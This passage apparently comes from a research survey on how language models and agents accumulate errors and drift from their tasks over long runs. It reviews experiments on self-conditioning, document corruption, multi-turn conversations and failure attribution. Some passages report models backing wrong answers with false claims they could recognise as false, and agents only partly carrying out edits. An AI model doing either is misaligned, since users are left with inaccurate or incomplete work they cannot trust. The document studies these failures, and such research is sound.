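They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and allowing no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so the models did worse than the pⁿ argument predicts from their first-turn accuracy.

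The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date at the same time. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a simpler record, a counter they wrote out and raised by one at every step. How fast errors build up therefore depends on how much work each step involves.

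Accuracy might fall because the context grows longer or because it fills up with errors. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They kept the format the same and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which shows an effect of length. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

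Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but errors in the context still lowered their accuracy. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but got worse as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, since a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

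The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, in which reinforcement learning has trained them to reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken a model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn from scratch, and the traces the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

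Other ways of making the models reason were less effective. Gemma3 models that followed a prompt to think step by step still self-conditioned. When prompted to check their previous total before each turn, they improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing from these checks, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

If the thinking models avoided self-conditioning by ignoring their earlier answers, the benefit may not carry over to agents. A model can recompute the running total from the words the user named, but a programming agent has to build on the code it has already written.

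### Reasoning models and inherited errors

Reasoning models do worse when they have to examine errors they are shown. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked them to check each one before solving the problem. The failed solutions came from three strong open-weight models, so most were not the tested model's own. The researchers used mathematics, science, code and puzzle problems that these three models solved only some of the time.

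Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. On problems from AIME 2024, an American competition, one failed solution in the context lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 52 to 18 percent. GPT-5's score fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent on the same problems, but from 87.5 to 81.7 percent on those from 2025. Errors in the context can therefore still lower a model's score when it thinks, although the effect on the strongest models was small.

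The same experiments give some of the best evidence that models carry over the approach of a failed attempt as well as its individual mistakes. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24, so each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues measured how much two attempts differed by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. When the context included a failed solution, the models' new attempts were closer to it than the attempts they made without seeing one, even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong.

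GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate when it revised its own answers over several rounds. It did better by solving each problem many times from scratch and taking the most common answer.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models attempted each spatial puzzle in a set 50 times, with and without two of their own earlier wrong answers in the conversation. GPT-4.1's success rates on the puzzles with and without the wrong answers were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.52 and 0.73, so the wrong answers had far less effect on which puzzles these models could solve. However, a high correlation does not rule out a general fall in accuracy.

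Errors also tend to cluster within a long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that when 15 percent of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. That figure alone does not show that the early errors caused the later ones, since a hard question would produce both.

### Removing the errors from view

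If errors in the context cause more errors, hiding them should reduce later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The model kept its total correct for longer as the window got smaller.

This works because the next total depends only on the last one and the words just named. Most long tasks depend on more of the earlier steps. In the cache example, a three-step window would have hidden the note about the race condition by the time the agent was removing needless copies. A window that also dropped the user's request would have made the drift worse.

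An agent's mistake can also persist after its history is corrected. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through a planning task, after each had saved a wrong value. In one condition, they rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value saved. Another model then took over and got 44 percent of the next few values right, compared with 50 percent when it saw the original history. In another condition, they kept the original history and added a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value. The share was 66 percent with this note, compared with 51 percent with a neutral note.

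An accurate account of the error was more useful to the model that took over than a clean history. Agents can therefore inherit errors through their files and databases as well as through their context, and a sliding window does not remove errors from the files.

### How many steps models completed in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

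| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, managed more than 100.

These figures measure something different from the experiments with many turns, because the model receives all the words at once and never sees its own earlier answers. In principle, a model could also add the numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found the same pattern. They say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and often more than one correct plan.

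### Repeated editing of a document

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested accumulation on more realistic work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. It contains 310 work environments, each built around a real document with five to ten editing tasks. The researchers tested 19 models.

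Every task has an instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in order of date. A perfect round trip would leave the document unchanged, so the researchers can measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. A program for each field compares the contents of the two versions. The recipe program treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalizes a change from 200 g to 800 g.

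The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 edits. The models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that they did not need. Each edit ran in a new session with no record of earlier edits, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the document. Self-conditioning on a conversation therefore cannot explain the results.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for six of the models. The last two columns count critical errors, which Laban and colleagues define as drops of at least 10 points in one round trip.

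| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical error | Share of loss from critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and these models lost 6 points more on average with the tools than without them.

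The damage kept growing in longer runs, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 points after 100 edits. Document length also mattered more as the edits went on. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20.

However, the losses did not speed up. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at about 56 points instead of 71.5. This may be partly because the tasks began to repeat. Models lost much less when they performed the same edit and its reversal ten times than when the tasks varied. In a smaller experiment on 50 of the fields, GPT-5.4 ended at 87 points with one repeated edit and at 67 with varied ones.

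Average scores fall smoothly, but scores in most individual runs do not. A document often came through many rounds almost intact, then lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. Such critical errors accounted for at least 80 percent of the loss for every model. Laban and colleagues reject the description "death by a thousand cuts". According to their analysis, the stronger models did better because they made critical errors later and less often, not because they made fewer small ones.

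This is strong evidence against the view that many small errors add up, at least for document editing. Most of the accumulated error in these runs comes from a few large errors, as in the worst case behind the εT² result. The measurement is coarse, though, because each round trip includes two edits of a document several thousand tokens long. A sudden drop could come from one bad decision or from many small errors made during the same edit.

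Laban and colleagues list other limits. A good score means the content was preserved, but the first edit may still have been poor, since a poor edit can be easy to reverse. When the score is bad, it is unclear which of the two edits caused the damage. The benchmark leaves out planning, communication and edits that cannot be reversed, and no user asks for corrections along the way. The tool setup was simple, and a better one might give different results. Laban told the trade publication IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

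### From a damaged result to a different task

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence about drift is that the task stays fixed. In the running sum, the user names the words to add at every turn. In DELEGATE-52, every session begins with a complete instruction. A model that is told what to do at each step has little opportunity to switch to a different problem. Damage to the work accumulates instead, such as a wrong total or a ledger with missing entries. A model with a wrong total has made an error but has not drifted, because doing its current task perfectly would produce the right total.

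For accumulation to explain drift, the small departures would also have to change what later steps aim at. For example, an agent that measures lookup times has made a small departure. It drifts if later steps treat the measurement as the goal, but accumulation explains that drift only if several departures together caused the change of goal.

Researchers could test this by adapting the method Sinha and colleagues used for errors. They would insert small shifts of aim into an agent's history, each acceptable by itself, such as a remark about slow searches or a timing benchmark. They would vary the number of shifts and record how often the agent still completed the original repair. Accumulation would be a good explanation if the completion rate fell steadily as shifts were added and removing any one of them made little difference, but if one shift accounted for most of the fall, a single decisive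 step would explain it better.

None of the experiments above does this, but some come close. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether models attempted the edits they were given in 12,409 cases from the main experiment. In 16.7 percent, the model carried out only part of the instruction. Some of these may be small-scale drift, since even a perfect version of a simplified edit would not be what the user asked for. But each happened within a single session, so the figure is not evidence that small departures build up into a simpler task.

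The same check found that about 8 percent of the edits in the lowest-scoring round trips were impossible because earlier damage had removed the parts of the document that the instruction referred to. In these cases the accumulated damage changed a premise of the task, but the model still had the original instruction and had not switched to another goal.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This is an example of errors leading to more errors, but the agent was still trying to find the right product.

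The inherited drift in *Inherited Goal Drift* comes closer to a change of task. But the weaker agent had already drifted, so the experiment tests whether another agent inherits a large departure, not whether small departures add up to one.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks, claims that small deviations accumulate into "qualitatively different, often unsafe outcomes". It cites work by Ross and colleagues on imitation learning but does not test the claim. The εT² result counts a step off the expert's path the same whether the learner is doing the right task badly or has begun another one, so it does not show that accumulated deviations lead from one to the other.

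## The view that one early step decides the outcome

In the document-editing experiments, a few large errors caused most of the damage. On the view that one early step decides the outcome, drift works the same way. At some point the model adopts a wrong task or a false premise, and its later work is competent but based on that mistake. In the cache example, this point might be step 5, where the agent recorded the slow search as the main bottleneck.

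The strongest argument for this view is that once the context contains a diagnosis or a plan, the model will most likely continue in a way that fits it. Steps that fit also tend to look sound, so no later step stands out as an error to repair, and the model can end up far from its task without making a second mistake. If this is right, correcting the one bad step should keep the model on its task, correcting most other steps should change nothing, and the number of steps after the bad one should matter little.

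Muru Zhang and colleagues described an earlier form of the idea in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number is prime. The models often began with a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim, such as a factorisation that does not hold. When asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 percent. The models therefore often made claims they could recognise as false, to fit the answer they had already given.

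Single sentences can also steer a chain of reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues had a model finish the same reasoning many times, either keeping a given sentence or replacing it with one of a different meaning, and compared the final answers. A few sentences had far more effect than the rest, typically those that set out a plan or reversed an earlier step. Such a sentence can correct the reasoning as well as lead it into error.

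### Answering before the user has finished

The best-known evidence for early commitment comes from conversations in which the model has to start before it has been given the whole task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn. A model that has been given the rate and the target but not the melting would answer three hours. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the right answer is five hours.

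GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which shard of the instruction to reveal next. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times with all of it in a single message and ten times with it split over several turns. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Splitting the instruction over several turns lowered scores by 39 percent on average. When the researchers put all the shards into one message as a list, scores fell by only about 5 percent, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss.

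Laban and colleagues divided the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. A model's best and worst conversations with the same instruction differed by about 50 points. They conclude that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation "get lost and do not recover".

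High unreliability could come from a single bad decision, but it could also have other causes. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. If a model passes in six conversations out of ten, its 90th percentile score is 100 and its 10th is 0, so its unreliability is at its maximum. This is true whether each failure came from one bad decision or from a small chance of error at every turn.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by accumulated errors. They split 31 instructions into two to eight shards and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with just two shards, and further splitting made little difference. If small errors built up from turn to turn, eight turns should have done far more harm than two.

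On the code and mathematics tasks, Laban and colleagues also compared conversations by when the model first proposed a full solution. The average score was 30.9 when this happened in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it happened in the last fifth. They suggest that early solutions contain guesses about details the user has not yet given, and that the model keeps building on these guesses after the user supplies the facts. The length of the solutions supports this explanation, since in most tasks solutions grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27 percent longer than those written from a complete instruction.

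This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not set when the models answered, and the instructions that led to early guesses may have been harder. The simulation also stopped as soon as an answer was correct. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth and raise that group's score. The overall loss does not have this problem. In the published version of the study, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that they scored each conversation by its best answer, which gives the model several tries instead of the one it gets with a single message.

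Newer models lose less, but still a good deal. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models the split instructions and scored their final answers from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

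Some of the loss may have causes other than an early commitment. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a loss in question answering both with and without document retrieval. With retrieval, splitting a question changes which documents the system finds, even if the meaning stays the same. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a gap between what users intend and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. If they are right, an early guess can be a reasonable response to an incomplete request. It becomes drift when the model keeps relying on it after the user has supplied the missing fact.

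### Removing one reply at a time

To test whether a specific reply caused a failure, Li and colleagues edited finished conversations using a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate all its later replies, while keeping the user's messages the same. They selected 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced each earlier reply one at a time, about six per conversation.

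Removing a single reply improved the result in 63.7 percent of the conversations. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned failure into success in 76 of 157 cases. On average, 57.6 percent of the replacements in a conversation left its score unchanged. These results are consistent with the view that a few replies greatly affect the result while the rest have almost no effect.

But only 51 of the 237 conversations, or about a fifth, had exactly one reply whose removal helped. The other 100 of the 151 that improved had several. The critical replies were not usually early, either. Removing earlier replies helped only slightly more than removing later ones (the correlation between position and effect was −0.139).

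Chance probably inflates the 63.7 percent. Models give varying results even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. A conversation that failed once might succeed on a second try without any edit, and six replacements give it six more tries. The researchers compared each edited conversation with the original result, not an unedited rerun, so they could not subtract these chance successes. But deleting a bad reply is a weaker remedy than correcting it, so the method may also miss some replies that did decide the outcome.

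Earlier replies can help as well as harm. When Li and colleagues replaced all of them at once on the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. In a smaller comparison, the gain was almost the same with filler as long as the original replies, so the content of the replies affected the outcome and the gain did not come simply from a shorter context.

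### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

Developers who want to know why an agent failed face the same problem in longer runs, and researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that later studies have adopted. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

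Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

A run may contain several such mistakes, and the earliest counts as the decisive step.

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents. The agents tried to answer questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another test of general assistants. A program assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and some of them last 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

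The best of their automated methods, which used GPT-4o, found the exact step in 14.2 percent of cases. Researchers have since developed better methods. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model lists every local error in the log and supports each with a quotation. It then checks whether a later step repaired each error, and chooses among those that had a lasting effect or took more than half the run to repair.

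*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different difficulty, which is that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself, as when one wrong click leads to a series of failed searches. Its method, SOAP, feeds the log to a language model and scores each step by how far the model's internal representation of it differs from the common pattern. SOAP then adds part of each later step's score to the scores of the earlier steps that step draws on.

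The table shows how often each method named the exact step when it did not have the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly (Qi and colleagues) | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TrajDebug (Qi and colleagues) | 48.4% | 22.4% |
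| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The SOAP figures cover only half of the runs, because the researchers used the other half to build and tune the method. Even the best methods in the table miss the labelled step in about half of the short runs and two thirds of the Magentic-One runs.

The length of the logs is part of the difficulty. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough of a long log. They assembled 50 failures with a median log length of 286,000 tokens. Repeatedly prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised its F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608. On short logs such as those in Who&When, the extra prompts often made the model replace its answer with a wrong one.

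### One label for every failure

Low accuracy could also mean that many failed runs have no single decisive step. Who&When cannot be used to test this, because every run has exactly one label. Zhang and colleagues told the annotators to choose one agent and one mistake even if no mistake was obvious. The prompt that gives a model the whole log includes the same instruction about choosing an agent.

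The definition also makes decisive steps easy to find, because it assumes that every later step is corrected too. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, corrects the mistake at step 5, and sends an email to the wrong person at step 20. The run would succeed if step 3 and every later step were correct, so the definition, read literally, makes step 3 decisive even though it played no part in the failure.

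Annotators avoid this result by using their judgment. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to choose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, and Qi and colleagues asked them to ignore mistakes that the agent later repaired. These instructions are sensible, but they make the label an expert's opinion about a hypothetical run.

Experts often agree on which step was decisive, though less so on long runs. The annotators of Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled these by discussion. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed runs and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters. It was 0.91 on 400 tool-use runs, which average 29 steps, but 0.67 on 86 programming runs, which average 120. In about 8 percent of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step. High agreement means that people who follow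 the same instructions choose the same step. Nobody asked the annotators whether correcting some other step would also have saved the run, and they might have agreed that it would.

A closer reading of 50 failed runs suggests that other errors often contribute to the failure. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in these runs, or 7.6 per run, including one critical error in each. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62 percent, and 7 percent were harmless. The remaining 104, about two per run, persisted until the end and may have contributed to the failure. The high repair rate is also evidence against the claim that models do not recover from a wrong turn, at least for agents that can see the results of their actions.

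In the 486 labelled runs, the critical error often came in the middle or later part of the run. Qi and colleagues say this is because agents usually gather information before they make the decisions that matter. Their labels are also more directly relevant to drift than those in Who&When, because they record what each critical error conflicted with. In 73 percent of the programming runs and 52 percent of the tool-use runs, the error conflicted with the task instruction, for example with a stated constraint. Some of these errors will be failed attempts at the right task, so the figures are upper limits on how often the agent departed from the task at the critical error.

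### Several decisive steps, or none

In the cache run, the agent could have saved the repair at any step from the third onward. At step 3, it could have noted that a lock, which makes other threads wait, would prevent the collision however slow the search was. At step 4, it could have written a test in which two threads collide instead of the benchmark. At step 5, it could have recorded that the race was still open, and at step 6 or 7 it could have added the lock. Even at step 8, a test with two threads would have exposed the fault before the agent wrote its report.

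If the decisive step is the earliest of these, it is step 3, where the agent only made a true remark. Step 6, where the agent sped up the search, is a more natural choice, but that change would have been harmless if the agent had added a lock afterwards. The first step that was wrong when the agent took it may be step 8, where it stopped work without fixing the race condition.

Correcting one step might also only postpone the drift. An agent that tends to improve whatever it measures could write the test with two threads, find that it runs slowly, and start speeding it up. The definition excludes this by assuming that every later step is correct. A more realistic experiment would correct one step, let the same model continue many times, and compare its success rate with that of unedited reruns from the same point. Turn Surgery comes close to this but lacks the unedited reruns.

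Defenders of the view can reply that a step may be a good place to repair a run even if it isn't the sole cause of the failure, and the evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues turned their diagnoses of failed runs into advice and had agents attempt the same tasks again, which raised success by 10.8 percent on average. Advice drawn from a small set of past failures also raised success on new tasks, by 5.7 percent. Such advice can help even if the diagnosis names only one of several causes. A reminder that the race was still open would have helped the cache agent at any point after step 2.

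For this purpose, a score for every step is more informative than a single label. SOAP already ranks all the steps in a run. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score an action by how much more likely reinforcement learning has made it:

A(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here s is the text so far, a is the action, π* gives its probability under the trained model, π_ref gives its probability under the model before that training, and β is a positive constant. A negative score means training made the action less likely, which suggests the action does not help complete the task. Under this scoring, a failed run can have one bad step, several or none. Benchmarks that count only an exact match with a single labelled step do not measure how many bad steps a run has.

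## The view that the original task loses its hold as the context grows

On this view, a model can also leave its task even when every step is sound, because the request has less and less effect on what it writes. Newer text affects the output more than the request does, the model uses an outdated version of a fact instead of the current one, or a summary leaves out what the user asked for.

The cache example fits this description. By step 7, the most recent text in the agent's context was about lookup times and copied records and did not mention customers seeing old prices. An engineer given only that text would probably have removed the needless copy too. This would explain why drifted runs look competent and why reviewers struggle to find the faulty step. On this view, a run can drift without a growing error or a wrong decision.

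If this view is right, work on individual steps should be as good late in a run as early on, but drift should become more likely as more text builds up after the request. Repeating the request next to the current step should bring the model back to its original task, while correcting an earlier step should do little.

### Competition for attention

The proposed mechanism is attention, the operation through which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, an attention head (one of many such units in each layer of the network) gives every token in the context a relevance score z and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

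αⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Because the weights have a fixed sum, every added token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a request has s tokens, the context has n other tokens, and each request token scores higher than each of the others by a. The request's share of the weight is then

π = s·exp(a) / (s·exp(a) + n)

If all tokens score the same, a 50-token request among 5,000 other tokens gets 1 percent of the attention. If exp(a) is 100, each request token gets 100 times the weight of a token outside the request, and the request's share rises to 50 percent. With 50,000 other tokens, that share falls to 9 percent. An attention head could prevent this dilution by scoring the request higher as the context grows, and a model has many heads.

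The best-known test of this idea, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", talked to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers asked one copy a test question, and a program scored whether the answer followed that copy's prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

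The researchers then tracked the share of attention that the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, after text from the other copy had arrived. Simple dilution would have lowered it with every token. If current models behave the same way, a long chain of the model's own reasoning would weaken the request's influence very little, and tool output would weaken it more.

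Li and colleagues say their data show only that attention and obedience fell together. Their method for increasing attention on the system prompt kept models closer to their instructions, with a smaller loss of performance than two alternatives caused. Extra attention can therefore strengthen an instruction's effect, but this does not show that a loss of attention caused the drift.

### Distance between hidden states

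Other researchers look for drift in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token on the way to its prediction. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, gave six small models questions about common misconceptions and added one snippet of text per round for 15 rounds. They compared the final hidden state after round t, hₜ, with the state when the model saw no added text, h₀:

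D = 1 − (hₜ · h₀) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖h₀‖)

This cosine distance is 0 when the two states point in the same direction. For Llama3-8B with relevant snippets, it was 0.1925 after the first round, peaked at 0.2394 after the third and ended at 0.2116, so about nine tenths of the final distance was already present after one snippet. For Falcon3-7B, it fell from 0.3431 to 0.3072. Wei and colleagues nonetheless conclude that internal drift grows as context accumulates, and that the risk of hallucination grows with it.

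Any added text moves the hidden state, because the state reflects everything the model has read. To show that a model is leaving its question, the researchers would have needed to compare their snippets with text of the same length that keeps the model on the question, but their only baseline has no added text.

Their measure of change in attention, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has a similar weakness. It levels off at about 0.69, which they interpret as a point at which attention "locks" and errors become hard to correct. But the measure's maximum with natural logarithms is ln 2, or about 0.693, and the divergence was already above 0.67 after one round. Comparing attention over a short prompt with attention over a much longer one could give a value near the maximum whatever the model was doing. The published data also have a problem, because the hallucination rates for Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B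 are identical to four decimal places at rounds 7, 9, 11 and 15.

### Length without competition

Long contexts lower performance, and competition for attention is not the only cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. They separately tested whether the model could recite the evidence and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens inserted, Llama-3.1-8B did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions.

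The loss remained when the filler was only spaces, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. Nothing was then competing for attention, so dilution cannot explain the loss. The loss also remained when the evidence came immediately before the question.

The effect varied widely among the commercial models of the time. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6 points on mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions.

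In one example, the prompt states that x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46, then asks for x₃ after 25,000 spaces. The model worked out that x₂ equals 100, but three steps later wrote that it did not have the value of x₂. It was still trying to find x₃, but its reasoning had failed. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the view were right, which is sound reasoning from a model that has lost track of its task.

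### A count that the model has to carry

In an October 2026 experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* measured the two separately. The small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to copy a code and add two numbers, which required only the current record. It also had to write how many records it had processed, which it could do by adding one to the count in its previous answer.

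In 20 undisturbed runs, the count was right at all 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every record, the count failed in all 20 runs and was wrong on 63 percent of the lines. The error rate for work on the current record barely changed, at 0.58 percent with the block and 0.77 percent without it. A second machine showed the same pattern.

The counting errors came from text placed between the model's last answer and the current record, not from the growth of the context. They look like the view's central prediction, since each step stays sound while the model loses track of something it should have carried along. But the software removed each irrelevant block after the model had answered, so the blocks never built up. At step 100 they made the prompt only about 14 percent longer, and the undisturbed runs grew far beyond that length without a counting error.

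Further tests suggest that the model took the count from its last answer. When the experimenter made one count 10 too high, all 20 runs carried the error forward. An exact reminder before every record corrected the error within two steps. With the irrelevant blocks present, the same reminder prevented every counting error, while 19 of 20 runs had errors when given neutral text of the same length instead. A test of whether a block's content or its form causes the errors was inconclusive.

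Keeping a count is different from keeping to a goal, and the model seems to have kept following its instructions. They appeared only once, at the start, and it still processed the records correctly hundreds of steps later, though it may have done so partly by imitating its own earlier answers.

### Outdated facts

Fan and colleagues study state drift in their narrower sense, in which an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact, constraint or dependency although the current one is in its context. To separate this from other failures, judge models asked a series of questions about each one and stopped at the first that explained it:

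1. Was the correct fact missing from the context?
2. Was the reference answer itself unclear?
3. Did the answer fail to address what the question was about?
4. Was the answer correct but badly formatted?
5. Should the model have declined to answer?
6. Did the model use the current fact and then reason wrongly from it?

A failure counted as drift only if none of these explained it and the answer matched an outdated or otherwise wrong version of the fact. A second pass aimed at reclassifying every candidate then removed between 32 and 47 percent of them.

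The cleanest result comes from a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark on long chat histories, in which the prompt includes every conversation needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judges from two model families both classed 16 of those failures as state drift (44 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 60 percent). State drift was the largest category of failure, although it accounted for failures on only about 5 percent of all the questions.

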